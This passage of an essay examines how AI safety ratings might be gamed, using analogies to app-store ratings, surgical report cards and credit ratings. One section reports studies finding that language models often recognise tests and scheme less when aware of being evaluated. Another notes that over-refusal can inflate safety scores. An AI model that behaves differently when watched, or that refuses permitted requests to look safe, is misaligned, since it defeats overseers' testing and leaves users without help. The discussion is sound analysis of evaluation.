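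In September 2017, Apple began letting developers keep an app's ratings when they updated it. Leyden followed actively competing apps for a year before and a year after the change. The old policy had led developers to update highly rated apps less often, and the effect was larger for apps that depended more on ratings. Developers also seem to have done less work under the old policy, rather than saving their changes for fewer, larger updates.

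App developers can still reset their ratings. Apple's *Ratings, reviews, and responses* advises them to do so sparingly, because having few ratings may put people off an app. Resetting is most useful to apps with bad ratings, since apps with good ratings can simply keep them.

AI raters face a similar decision each time a provider changes a model. If every safety update removed a good score until someone repeated the tests, providers might put off small fixes. If the old score stayed, it could describe a model that no longer exists. A provider can also retire a badly rated model and release its successor under a new name. Buyers may then trust the successor more than they should until a rater has tested it.

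### When the provider and deployer share the work

A provider and a deployer may each leave safety work to the other. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider that sells access to several competing deployers. Its example is travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking.

The provider first decides how much safety training to do, then negotiates a fee with each deployer separately. Each deployer decides how much training to add, and finally the deployers compete for customers. Deployers pay for accidents through fines and lost reputation. The provider pays nothing directly, but it can charge more for a safer model. A deployer's cost for each unit it sells is

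cost = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here k is the amount of safety data the deployer adds, and n is the provider's amount. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because the provider's general data is less useful for a particular job than the deployer's own. The cost of avoidable accidents depends on b, and β sets how quickly those accidents fall as safety data increases. The rest of the cost, a, would remain even with perfect training.

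Each deployer adds data until a further unit would cost more than the accidents it prevents. This gives it a target for the total, and it makes up only what the provider hasn't supplied. With a target of 100 units, the results would be:

| Provider's useful contribution | Added by each deployer | Total in the finished product |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 40 | 60 | 100 |
| 60 | 40 | 100 |
| 120 | 0 | 120 |

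When the provider raises its contribution from 40 to 60, deployers save money but the finished product is no safer. Tsoy does not include ratings in the analysis, but the result implies that a rater who tested only the provider's AI model would report an improvement, even though pupils using the tutoring apps built on it faced the same risk as before.

The provider may also invest too little, because it receives only part of the benefit. Suppose extra safety training would cost it $60,000 and save each of ten deployers $10,000. The deployers would save $100,000 in total, but if the provider can recover only half of that through its fees, it loses $10,000. The deployers would gain by paying for the training together, but each negotiates alone. In the model, the provider invests more when it charges a flat subscription than when it charges by the amount of text processed.

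A deployer with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals, so competing deployers generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. But competition also reduces each deployer's sales, which gives it less to gain from preventing accidents. If the deployers' products are moderately similar (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and β is 1, going from two deployers to ten in a market of fixed size lowers each one's safety target by a third. The provider's incentive to do safety training grows, however, because the training now benefits ten customers. With enough deployers, the provider may do all the safety training itself.

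A rating could enter this model by making customers punish accidents more severely, which would raise b. The deployer's target is

target = (β × b × A / λ)^(1 / (1 + β))

where A is how strongly its profit depends on its costs and λ is the price of a unit of safety data. If β is 1, doubling b raises the target by 41% and cuts avoidable accidents by 29%, as long as the provider contributes less than the target. The effect is smaller than the increase in the penalty because each extra unit of data prevents fewer accidents than the last.

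Shifting some of the existing liability from deployers to the provider would not change how safe the model is, because the provider would raise its fees to cover the cost. Deployers that use an open-weight model generally end up with less safety training in total, because no paid provider adds more for them.

Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes all deployers are alike. The main measure of welfare excludes any harm to users that companies don't have to pay for. Tsoy's model is therefore most useful for accidents that damage a company's own business, such as bad advice to a customer. It doesn't show what a provider would spend to prevent its AI from helping with a biological attack.

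### Why newcomers can be less safe

Tsoy's companies already have customers and reputations to lose. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) models an established company and a newcomer with less at stake. Both divide their training data between performance and safety. Either company's reputation suffers if its model is too unsafe, but the newcomer has more leeway because it has fewer users and attracts less attention from the public and regulators.

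The newcomer can then match the established company's performance with a limited amount of data, even if the established company has an infinite amount. This is because the established company gives up some performance to meet its stricter safety limit, and more data can't recover it. In settings based on language models, the amount of data the newcomer needs at first grows in proportion to its rival's data. It then grows more slowly, so that when the rival's data increases tenfold, the newcomer needs only about 5.6 times as much as before, and eventually it stops growing.

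Ratings that cover only well-known companies could add to this advantage. Users who left a rated model for a new, unrated one might get similar performance with weaker safeguards. Rating newcomers from their first release would help, but would also make it harder for them to compete. In the model, a newcomer needs more data the closer its safety limit is to the established company's.

Jagadeesan and colleagues assume that newcomers face less scrutiny, which won't always be true. xAI is much younger than Google, but Common Sense Media has already issued a public warning about xAI's chatbot, Grok. The assumption is more plausible for a small company whose model runs unseen inside other products.

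### A simulated market for benchmarks

Providers can also do well on a rating by improving what it measures at the expense of other things that users need. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, by Dave, Truong and colleagues at Stanford University (2026), simulates this with six providers, an evaluator that publishes benchmark scores, a regulator, the media, four kinds of funder and 51 groups of consumers. In the main runs, language models make the decisions of the providers, regulator and funders, while fixed rules govern the media and consumers. Each run lasts 40 rounds, and each round represents a month.

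Every simulated AI model has six abilities, including safety, and each benchmark weights them differently. Providers can't see the exact weights, but they learn from their scores which abilities to work on. Consumers use published scores when choosing a provider, but their satisfaction depends on how well the model meets their own needs. On average, the benchmarks give reasoning and coding more weight than consumers do. They give communication too little weight early in a run and safety too little later.

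A smaller example shows how a model's score can rise more than its users' satisfaction. A model starts at 60 for both reasoning and safety. Its users value the two equally, but the benchmark gives reasoning 80% of the weight. If the provider raises reasoning to 80, the model's score rises from 60 to 76 and its users' satisfaction from 60 to 70. Raising safety to 80 instead would have satisfied users just as much, but the score would have reached only 64. A provider that wants a higher score will therefore choose reasoning, and the benchmark will then overstate how satisfied users are.

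Dave and colleagues used the simulation to test whether keeping benchmarks private reduces this gap. Making them all private narrowed the gap on 10 of 13 benchmarks but widened it on the three for instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. The clinical benchmark was supposed to test mainly knowledge, but its private version weighted general reasoning more heavily. Providers had become strong in general reasoning, so scores rose although the models were no better for clinical users.

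Keeping the tests private had no consistent effect by itself. When the private tests used the same weights as the public ones, each benchmark's gap widened in 40% to 70% of runs, about what chance would produce. Gray Swan and other raters with private test items therefore also need to check that those items measure what users think they measure.

The simulation can't predict how large these effects would be in a real market, because its results depend on the benchmark weights and consumer needs that its designers chose. When they measured the gap only for consumers who cared most about safety, the result changed direction on four of the 13 benchmarks. Companies also can't enter or leave the simulated market, so the simulation can't test the newcomer's advantage. Dave and colleagues present the simulation as a way to generate hypotheses, and the one about private tests would be fairly easy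 to check on real leaderboards.

### Models that recognise a test

Most safety scores rest on the assumption that a model behaves in ordinary use as it did in the test, which is doubtful if the model can tell the two apart. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have rated the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group and 50% for guessing. Both models and people found tests easier to spot when the transcript showed an agent carrying out a task.

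Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) measured how often models secretly broke rules or withheld information. They did so less often the more aware they were of being tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, which makes safety testing before release less reliable.

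A provider could therefore get an inflated score without trying to deceive anyone. The distortion might also vary between models, because a more capable model may be better at noticing an artificial scenario. If so, part of its lead on a safety leaderboard would reflect how well it recognises tests. Faisal's results can't show how much, if any, of the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash comes from recognising tests.

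Private test items prevent a model from memorising the answers, but the model can still recognise an unpublished scenario as a test. Realistic tasks make this harder, and records of real use would show whether the scores match how the model behaves outside tests. Providers have most of those records, so an outside rater would need their cooperation or data from deployers.

### Changes between editions of the AI Safety Index

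Of the eight companies in both the Winter 2025 and Summer 2026 editions of the AI Safety Index, only Meta got a higher grade, and four got lower ones. If companies had learned to inflate their grades, the grades would probably have risen.

Grades may have fallen because reviewers expected more as models became more capable, and new incidents can lower a grade even if a company's procedures have improved. The lower grades therefore don't show that the index failed to improve safety or that these companies became less careful. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), the Future of Life Institute's announcement of the Winter 2025 edition, reports that scores for current harms had fallen well below those in earlier editions and attributes much of the fall to incidents involving ChatGPT.

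Companies seem to have become more willing to give information to the institute. Cumming reports that five leading companies took part in its survey for the first time in that edition. Answering a questionnaire takes much less work than retraining a model, so it is a likely first response. The answers give reviewers more information, but they don't by themselves make any company's chatbot safer.

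A clearer improvement, like Meta's rise, would be hard to separate from the effect of new laws. Researchers could compare practices scored by the index with similar unscored ones, much as Dafny and Dranove compared health plans' published and unpublished measures. Faster improvement on the scored practices would suggest that the index had an effect. It could also mean that companies were neglecting the unscored practices, so researchers would need to check whether those had got worse.

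## How suppliers avoid customers who would lower their scores

Suppliers can also raise a score without improving anything, by turning away the customers who would lower it. The best evidence comes from heart surgery, where published death rates depend heavily on how ill the patients were beforehand.

Suppose a surgeon operates on 100 people a year. Eighty are routine cases with a 1% risk of dying, and twenty are very ill, with a 10% risk, so 2.8 patients die on average. If the surgeon declines the twenty very ill patients, the published death rate falls from 2.8% to 1% with no change in skill. But if those twenty each have a 20% chance of dying without surgery, four of them die on average instead of two, and deaths among the original hundred rise from 2.8 to 4.8.

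Risk adjustment should remove the reward for turning away sicker patients. A rater compares the surgeon's deaths with the number expected for patients that ill, which is 2.8 for all hundred patients and 0.8 for the eighty routine ones. The surgeon then looks average with or without the other twenty.

*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) explains why avoiding sick patients can still improve a surgeon's score. Surgeons know things about their patients that aren't in the records. Suppose all twenty very ill patients have a 10% risk of death according to the records, but the surgeon can tell that ten have a 5% risk and ten have a 15% risk. A surgeon who declines only the riskier ten will have 1.3 deaths on average across all remaining patients, against an expected 1.8, and will look 28% better than average.

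Weak surgeons have a further reason to avoid hard cases if their results fall furthest behind a good surgeon's on those cases. Luck also gives surgeons a reason to avoid very ill patients, whose results vary more. A few unexpected deaths can put a surgeon at the bottom of a ranking, which probably hurts more than a few unexpected survivals help.

### The New York and Pennsylvania report cards

New York published death rates for bypass surgery by hospital from December 1990 and by surgeon from 1992. Pennsylvania published both from November 1992. Earlier researchers mostly studied patients who had the operation, which is a poor way to detect avoidance because it leaves out the patients surgeons turned away.

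Dranove and colleagues instead followed about 1.77 million Medicare patients hospitalized with a heart attack between 1987 and 1994. A heart attack is an emergency, so hospitals had little control over who arrived. About 13% of these patients had bypass surgery within a year. The researchers compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in all other states, then with changes in Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey alone.

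They measured how ill patients were by what hospitals had spent on them in the year before. From 1990 to 1994, that figure fell by 7% among bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania, the two states with report cards. It fell by 1.6% in the three neighbouring states and barely changed across the country outside the two report-card states. Among heart attack patients, it rose by 8% to 9% in all three groups. Surgeons in New York and Pennsylvania were therefore operating on healthier people, although heart attack patients there were not getting healthier. In the full analysis, the report cards led surgeons to operate on patients who were 3.7% to 5.3% less ill, measured by earlier spending or days in hospital.

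The table shows the estimated effects on heart attack patients, in percentage points. "Sicker" patients are those who had been in hospital during the previous year. Angioplasty opens a blocked artery without surgery. The ranges come from assuming that New York's report cards took effect in either 1991 or 1993.

| Within a year of the heart attack | Healthier patients | Sicker patients |
|---|---|---|
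| Had bypass surgery | +0.8 to +1.4 | close to zero |
| Had angioplasty | −1.0 to −1.7 (could be chance) | −1.5 to −1.7 |
| Returned to hospital with heart failure | −0.2 | +2.1 |
| Returned to hospital with another heart attack | −0.1 to −0.2 (could be chance) | +0.4 |
| Died | +0.1 to +0.4 (could be chance) | +0.4 to +0.8 (only the higher figure is significant) |

Healthier patients had more operations but gained little from them, while sicker patients did clearly worse and hospitals spent 5% to 6% more on them. Dranove and colleagues conclude that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run.

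Yet the share of bypass patients who died within a year fell by about one percentage point. Anyone who looked only at those patients would have concluded that the report cards were saving lives.

The report cards also improved the matching of patients to hospitals, though not enough to offset the harm. Teaching hospitals in the two states took on more of the severely ill heart attack patients, who probably had the most to gain from a good hospital.

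The harm looks too large for lost procedures to explain all of it, however. Among every hundred sicker patients, at most 1.7 missed an angioplasty and the number having bypass surgery hardly changed, yet about two more returned with heart failure. Dranove and colleagues point to delays in treatment, which they found, and to other changes in care that their data don't cover. Because only two states had report cards, something unrelated to the cards may also have contributed. The estimate for heart failure falls to about 1.5 percentage points when those states are compared with the three neighbouring states. The evidence that surgeons shifted towards healthier patients is stronger than the evidence on how much this harmed sicker patients.

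### Surgeons' own accounts and the racial gap

In 1995, Schneider and Epstein surveyed a random half of Pennsylvania's cardiologists and heart surgeons (published 1996). Of the surgeons, 63% said they were less willing to operate on severely ill patients because of the state's guide. Of the cardiologists, who refer patients to surgeons, 59% said they had more difficulty finding a surgeon for such patients, but 87% said the guide had little or no influence on which surgeon they recommended. The guide seems to have affected which patients surgeons accepted much more than which surgeons cardiologists recommended.

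Surgeons who disliked the guide had a reason to exaggerate its harm, and many distrusted it. 79% of respondents named inadequate risk adjustment as one of its most important limitations. Still, their answers fit what Dranove and colleagues found in hospital records.

New York's public reports cover bypass surgery but not repair of a torn aorta. In a survey described in *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026), 66% of the state's heart surgeons said they would be less likely to take a high-risk bypass patient than an equally risky patient with a torn aorta. The report cards may not explain the whole difference, because a torn aorta is usually fatal if untreated, which gives surgeons another reason to operate.

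Surgeons who can't measure a risk directly may judge it by a patient's race. Werner, Asch and Polsky (2005), in *Racial profiling*, compared the treatment of white patients with that of black and Hispanic patients after a heart attack. The gap in bypass surgery widened in New York right after the first report card, but not significantly in the comparison states. The gaps in angioplasty and diagnostic heart catheterisation did not change in the same way. This suggests the bypass report card widened the gap, because a general worsening of care for minority patients would probably have affected the other procedures too. The bypass gap later returned to about its earlier size, so surgeons or the reporting system may have adjusted. The study doesn't show what the surgeons were thinking.

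### Evidence that avoidance is limited

Researchers who defend New York's system also have evidence. In *The effects of New York's bypass surgery provider profiling*, Peterson, DeLong and colleagues (1998) found that the share of older New Yorkers who left the state for bypass surgery fell from 12.5% to 11.3% between 1987 and 1992. Heart attack patients became more likely to have the operation. Deaths within 30 days of surgery fell by 33%, compared with 19% nationwide.

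Most of these findings are compatible with hospitals avoiding sicker patients. Dranove and colleagues also found more bypass surgery, but the extra operations went to healthier patients. However, Peterson and colleagues found that surgical patients' risk was rising, which conflicts with that result. Their data end in 1992, before Pennsylvania's report cards could have had much effect. Hospitals may also record patients' illnesses more thoroughly once doing so improves their adjusted scores, but they can't change the previous year's bills.

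The strongest evidence against such avoidance comes from England, where the National Health Service began publishing named surgeons' death rates for planned bowel cancer surgery in June 2013. Vallance, Fearnhead and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of public reporting of surgeons’ outcomes on patient selection*, followed all 111,431 patients in the national audit, including those who never had an operation.

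| | Before publication | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who had major surgery | 63.3% | 63.2% |
| Predicted deaths within 90 days of planned surgery | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Actual deaths within 90 days of planned surgery | 2.8% | 2.1% |
| Actual deaths within 90 days of urgent or emergency surgery | 15.3% | 15.6% |

Surgeons did not operate on fewer patients, and their patients' predicted risk did not fall. Nor did surgeons relabel planned operations as urgent, which would have kept the results out of the published figures. Deaths fell faster than the earlier trend, and only for the operations the scores covered.

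The share of planned-surgery patients whose cancer had spread dropped from 9.6% to 7.2%, which could mean that surgeons avoided some of these patients. But the audit changed how it recorded this in 2013, and its data became less complete, so the drop may not be real. The study also had no comparison country, and the audit had published results for whole hospital trusts since 2010, so surgeons were already under some scrutiny. Even so, the study is good evidence that published death rates don't always lead surgeons to avoid risky patients. Surgeons may find it harder to decline a cancer patient, whose main hope of a cure is often an operation, than a heart patient who could have angioplasty or drugs instead.

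Studies of angioplasty again suggest that doctors in the United States avoid patients who could worsen their published results. In *Association of public reporting for percutaneous coronary intervention with utilization and outcomes*, Joynt, Blumenthal and colleagues (2012) found that 37.7% of Medicare heart attack patients had angioplasty in three states that published results, compared with 42.7% in seven nearby states that did not. Overall death rates were no different. Doctors in the reporting states may have been skipping procedures that would have done little good, or avoidance may have harmed too few patients to affect the overall death rate.

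### Changing what counts towards the score

In 2006, New York's public report cards stopped counting angioplasty patients in cardiogenic shock, whose hearts can't pump enough blood. If the report cards had been causing doctors to avoid these patients, more of them should then have had angioplasty. McCabe and colleagues found that shock patients became 28% more likely to have the procedure in New York and 9% more likely in four comparison states (summarised in Healio's *Change in public reporting standards may lead to greater use of PCI*, 2016). Their risk of dying in hospital fell by 24% in New York and 9% in the comparison states.

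Bangalore, Guo and colleagues (2016), in *Rates of Invasive Management of Cardiogenic Shock in New York*, examined the same change and got a less encouraging result. The share of shock patients who had angioplasty rose from 31.1% to 40.7% in New York, but from 41.2% to 57.8% in Michigan, which had no public reporting. Comparisons with New Jersey and California gave similar results. McCabe and colleagues studied many more patients, but the disagreement makes it hard to say how much the new rule achieved. Both teams found that New York still treated a smaller share of its shock patients than the other states did.

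Leaving the riskiest patients out of the score also means it no longer covers their care. Dranove and colleagues suggest instead scoring hospitals on everyone who arrives with an illness, rather than everyone who has an operation. If a hospital declined to operate on a heart attack patient who then died, the death would still count in its figures.

The incentive to avoid patients also depends on whether the score is for a hospital or a surgeon. Zhang (2011), in *Are Two Report Cards Better than One?*, argues that a hospital's score encourages its surgeons to pass each patient to the most suitable colleague, while a surgeon's own score encourages the surgeon to avoid risky patients altogether.

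### Which AI ratings reward turning users away

An AI provider can't raise its score on a fixed test by turning away users. Gray Swan gives every model the same scenarios, so a company that barred teenagers would keep the same score.

A provider can protect its safety score by making its model refuse more requests, even if the model then also refuses to answer a worried pupil's question about self-harm. Artificial Analysis makes this less rewarding by giving credit for harmless answers. Counting the patients a hospital declined to operate on would similarly make it less rewarding for the hospital to turn patients away.

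Incident counts are much closer to surgical death rates. Suppose a companion app has 900,000 adult users and 100,000 teenagers, and each year one adult in 100,000 and one teenager in 5,000 suffers serious harm that somebody reports. That makes nine incidents among adults and 20 among teenagers, or 29 per million users. If the company bars teenagers, the rate falls to 10 per million, although the app is no safer for anyone still using it. If the teenagers move to a small app that nobody monitors, the harm they suffer there may not appear in any count.

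The AI Safety Index partly has this problem, because incidents like those involving ChatGPT can lower a company's grade, and a chatbot with more users has more chances to harm someone. The reviewers can take the number of users into account, but they have no standard formula for it.

To adjust incident counts properly, a rater would need to know how many people use each product, their ages and what they use it for. Providers hold most of this information, and the ages are unreliable because users can lie. Shahian, Normand and Torchiana (2001) judged every existing method of risk adjustment for heart surgery to be substantially imprecise, even though surgical raters can use hospital records for each patient, which is far more information than an AI rater would usually have.

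Zhang's distinction could matter here too. If a rater published one incident rate for a whole company, the company would gain by sending risky conversations to its safest model. But if the rater published a separate rate for each model, the safest model's team would have a reason to keep those conversations away from it.

Deployers could also be tempted to avoid customers who would lower their scores. A tutoring company judged on complaints per school might stop selling to schools with many vulnerable pupils, even if its app suited those pupils better than the alternatives.

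### Teenagers on Character.AI

The clearest case of an AI company excluding a group of users is Character.AI, an app for chatting with AI characters. On 29 October 2025, it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. Several lawsuits had accused it of endangering children (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). According to K-12 Dive, the company cited news reports and regulators' questions about how such chats might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly."

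There is no evidence that a rating influenced the decision. Common Sense Media has reviewed the app, but the lawsuits and the pressure from regulators are enough to explain the change.

The comparison with surgery is also limited. A surgeon who declines a very ill patient may be withholding the best available treatment, whereas a teenager who loses a companion chatbot may be better off, depending on what they do instead.

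Before the ban took effect, Character.AI limited teenagers' daily hours and gave them lists of other teen forums and mental health resources, according to KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*. Jodi Halpern, a bioethics professor at UC Berkeley, still feared that some might harm themselves when the chats ended, and asked the state to issue a public warning.

No published figures seem to show where the teenagers went. Some may have moved to other companion apps or general chatbots such as ChatGPT, some may have stopped using AI for company, and others may have stayed by passing as adults. Each of these outcomes would affect their safety differently.

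Character.AI's later user numbers don't show whether minors who lost access moved to other apps. The company had about 12 million users and was losing $8 million to $9 million a month when it filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to DoNews' *赛道顶流陨落，国内玩家“折戟”，AI陪伴何去何从？* (2026), which cites Reuters. The user total isn't broken down by age, and adults may have left for other reasons. A better test would compare how 16- and 17-year-olds' choice of apps changed after they lost access on 25 November 2025 with how it changed among 18- and 19-year-olds, who kept access.

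### Companion apps in China

A larger group of users lost their chatbots in China in 2026, though because of a law rather than a rating. A government rule against AI services that lead to emotional dependence took effect in July, and ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent withdrew their companion apps (Stanciuc, 2026, *China switched off millions of AI boyfriends overnight*).

In the following weeks, *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (ABC News, 2026) reported that one woman cried for days after losing her AI boyfriend. Others described an "emotional void" in *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (Sixth Tone, 2026). These accounts show that losing a chatbot can be painful, but they don't show how many users looked for a replacement or whether the replacements were any safer.

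A fall in the use of existing Chinese companion apps could reflect the new rule, ordinary business failures or users moving to a different kind of companion. DoNews reports that other Chinese companion products closed in July and August, including one whose developer said its small team had to focus on other projects. Meanwhile, Tencent and others were developing new companion products built around games and interactive stories.

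## When rules and contracts depend on a rating

A rating can affect buyers who have never looked at it. Suppose a school district allows only tutoring apps whose model has a B or better from a particular rater. If an app's model falls to a C, every school in the district has to drop the app, whatever the teachers think of the grade. This is a rating-based rule, meaning a law, contract or policy whose terms depend on a published rating. There are few such rules for AI, but bond investors have been subject to them since the 1930s, and economists have measured some of their effects.

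### The investment-grade line

A bond is a loan that investors can trade. Credit rating agencies judge how likely the borrower is to repay it, and grade it from AAA for the safest down to D for a bond in default. Investors call bonds rated BBB− or higher investment grade, and those rated BB+ or lower speculative, high-yield or junk. Many rules treat these two neighbouring grades very differently.

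In 1936, the American bank regulator barred banks from buying bonds that the rating manuals classed as speculative. In 1975, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began approving particular agencies, whose ratings then counted under its rules. *Tiebreaker* (Bongaerts, Cremers and Goetzmann, 2009) reports that by the 2000s, a life insurer had to hold more than three times as much reserve capital against a BB bond as against a BBB one. Many pension and mutual funds also restrict speculative bonds in their charters. Institutions with some limit of this kind hold more than half of all corporate bonds.

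Suppose an insurer must set aside $1 for every $100 of a BBB bond and $3 for every $100 of a BB bond. It can't use that money to support other business, so it will charge the BB borrower a higher interest rate even if its own analysts consider the two bonds equally safe.

### What a place above the line is worth

A better rating usually lowers a company's borrowing costs, but that could be because investors learn from it. *Do Regulations Based on Credit Ratings Affect a Firm's Cost of Capital?* (Kisgen and Strahan, 2010) separates the effect of the rules from the effect of the information. In February 2003, the SEC approved a fourth agency, the Canadian firm DBRS, which was already rating American companies. Investors could read its ratings before the approval but could not use them to satisfy the rules.

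After the approval, bond yields (the return investors demand) moved toward the levels implied by DBRS's ratings. A DBRS rating one step better than the other agencies' was associated with a yield 0.39 percentage points lower, which would save a company borrowing $500 million about $2 million a year. The effect came mainly from DBRS's generous ratings and was larger near the investment-grade line, as we would expect if the rules were the cause. If approval had instead worked by improving investors' opinion of DBRS's judgement, its harsh ratings should have affected yields as much as its generous ones.

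Bongaerts and colleagues studied a different agency, Fitch, from 2000 to 2008. Standard & Poor's and Moody's rated almost all large American corporate bonds, and a Fitch rating was usually a third opinion. The most common rule used the lower rating if a bond had two and the middle rating if it had three.

| Standard & Poor's | Moody's | Fitch | Class under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment grade | Junk | No rating | Junk |
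| Investment grade | Junk | Investment grade | Investment grade |
| Investment grade | Junk | Junk | Junk |
| Investment grade | Investment grade | Junk | Investment grade |

A third rating could therefore raise a bond's class but never lower it. In about a quarter of cases, adding Fitch improved the rating that counted.

When a bond was near the line between investment grade and junk, its yield fell if Fitch rated it investment grade and did not change if Fitch rated it junk, a difference of 0.4 percentage points. Away from the line, Fitch's ratings had no detectable effect on yields. They were also the least accurate of the three agencies' ratings at predicting defaults over the following year, and added nothing significant to the information investors already had from Moody's and Standard & Poor's.

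Borrowers seem to have wanted Fitch's rating mostly for the class it might give them. The evidence is imperfect because borrowers choose when to ask for a third rating, and may ask when they expect good news. The researchers tried to correct for this by looking at changes in each bond's yield and by modelling when borrowers add a rating. The effects of DBRS and Fitch ratings were also about the same size, which is reassuring, although one study measured a single step on the scale and the other a change of class.

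### When a downgrade forces investors to sell

A rule can also push many buyers out of a market at once. In the early 2000s, insurers held about 34% of investment-grade corporate bonds but only 8% of junk bonds. When a bond was downgraded to junk, many of its owners wanted to sell, and the other insurers who might have bought it faced the same rule.

Ellul, Jotikasthira and Lundblad (2011), in *Regulatory pressure and fire sales in the corporate bond market*, found that insurers under more regulatory pressure were more likely to sell a downgraded bond. Their 2009 draft covers 1,179 bonds that fell to junk between 2001 and 2005. In the first three weeks, the typical bond lost more than 11% of its value, after adjusting for the wider market. By the sixteenth week, it had regained most of that.

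The rebound suggests that the price had fallen too far, since a bond that had simply become riskier would have stayed cheap. Bonds held by insurers with little spare capital fell by over 14% in the first five weeks, while those held by well-capitalised insurers fell by less than 8%. Ellul and colleagues found no comparable rebound in bonds downgraded to BBB−, just above the line. These bonds had bad news too, but their owners didn't have to sell.

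Nobody can observe a bond's true value, so the researchers had to infer it from later prices. An earlier study by Ambrose, Cai and Helwege found that insurers sold only a modest part of their holdings after a downgrade. But even modest selling can move prices a lot when few buyers are ready.

The forced sales moved the risk from insurers to investors the rules didn't cover, who earned unusually high returns for taking it. The sales did not make the borrowers any more likely to repay.

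A rule for AI could have a similar effect. If every public school in a state had to drop a model the week its grade fell, the companies whose school apps used it would all need a replacement at once. The disruption might be smaller, because an AI provider can serve new customers more easily than a bond market can find new buyers. But the downgraded provider could cut its price and sell the model to tutoring centres and families the rule didn't cover.

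### Ratings shopping

Until around 1970, investors paid for credit ratings by buying the agencies' manuals. Since then, the large agencies have mostly charged borrowers. Borrowers can therefore choose their rater and decide not to publish a rating they dislike.

Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Ratings shopping and asset complexity*, showed that choosing which rating to publish can inflate published ratings even if every agency is honest. Suppose a model deserves a safety score of 70, and each rater is equally likely to give it 60 or 80, so each rater's scores are right on average. If the provider must publish the first score it gets, the published score will average 70. If it can get two scores and publish the higher one, the average rises to 75, and with three it rises to 77.5.

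The bias depends on how much the raters disagree. If they gave 69 or 71 instead, publishing the higher of two ratings would raise the average only to 70.5. Skreta and Veldkamp argue that shopping became more tempting as financial products became more complex, because agencies disagreed more about them. They also conclude that more competition between agencies would make the problem worse.

AI providers could shop for favourable ratings in the same way. If a contract accepted a score from either SaferAI or AI Lab Watch, Meta would choose SaferAI, which scored it about four times as high. A rule that accepted "a recognised safety benchmark" would give providers even more choice. Google could cite Gray Swan's test of hidden instructions, on which its Gemini models do well, and omit Gray Swan's test of cheating, on which some of them do badly.

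Buyers who know about ratings shopping can discount a generous rating, but a rule that refers to the rating applies it as given. Bongaerts and colleagues found that Fitch's extra ratings tended to be more favourable than the existing ones, yet investors didn't accept lower yields because of this optimism. Fitch was especially generous where its rating could move a bond into investment grade. They regard this as suggestive evidence of shopping, but only at that boundary.

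Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, found that as Fitch gained market share, Moody's and Standard & Poor's gave higher ratings that were worse at predicting default. But the industries in which Fitch grew may have differed from others in ways that also affected ratings. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) controlled for such differences and found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings. This weakens the case that competition by itself inflates ratings.

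### When an uninformative rating is still worth buying

An agency that gave everyone a top rating should soon have no customers, because investors would ignore its ratings. Opp, Opp and Harris (2013), in *Rating agencies in the face of regulation*, explain how a rule can remove this check on agencies. In their model, a high rating is valuable both because it informs investors and because it gives whoever holds the bond a legal advantage. The legal advantage remains even when the rating gives investors no information.

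In a simplified example, a rating agency has 100 possible clients, 60 of which are sound. It can investigate them all for $10 million and give a top rating only to the sound ones, each of which will pay $0.5 million for investors to learn that it is sound. Or it can give every client a top rating without investigating, in which case investors learn nothing from the ratings. Clients will also pay for any legal advantage that comes with a top rating.

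| Legal advantage of a top rating, per client | Agency's profit if it investigates | Agency's profit if it gives everyone a top rating |
|---|---|---|
| None | $20 million | $0 |
| $0.2 million | $32 million | $20 million |
| $1 million | $80 million | $100 million |

The agency earns more by investigating than by rating everyone highly, unless the legal advantage exceeds $0.5 million per client. In the full model, an advantage below the threshold can make ratings either more or less informative, but any advantage increases the number of highly rated bonds.

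The example leaves out lawsuits, regulators and an agency's concern for its future reputation, but it still suggests a risk to watch for in AI. If providers want a certificate mainly because a purchasing form requires one, the firm that issues certificates most easily may win the business. Buyers may never notice how easily the certificate was issued, because they only needed it to complete the form.

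### Taking ratings out of American rules

After the 2008 financial crisis, in which many highly rated mortgage securities failed, Congress decided that federal rules relied too heavily on ratings. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required federal agencies to remove ratings from their regulations and find other ways to judge credit risk. In 2012, bank regulators replaced the ratings test with a requirement that banks judge for themselves whether a borrower can repay. The SEC removed ratings from its rules for money market funds in 2015.

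The change was far from complete. States regulate insurance in the United States, so the act did not change insurers' capital rules, which still use ratings for most corporate bonds. The act also did not remove ratings from private agreements, and fund charters, loan contracts and bond indexes still refer to them.

Ratings don't seem to have become more useful either. *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) found that after the act, agencies gave lower ratings and more false warnings of default, and investors learned less from their downgrades. But the act also made agencies easier to sue, and they may have rated more harshly to protect themselves, so the study can't isolate the effect of dropping ratings from the rules.

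A rule that stops using ratings needs another way to measure risk, which may be worse. In 2009, state insurance regulators replaced ratings for many mortgage securities with outside firms' estimates of losses. *Regulatory Forbearance in the U.S. Insurance Industry* found that the new system effectively eliminated the capital requirement for these securities, and that insurers then kept more of the poorly rated ones. Lawmakers who distrust AI safety ratings would face the same problem, because letting each company judge its own model could be more lenient than relying on any rater.

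### What AI laws and contracts ask for

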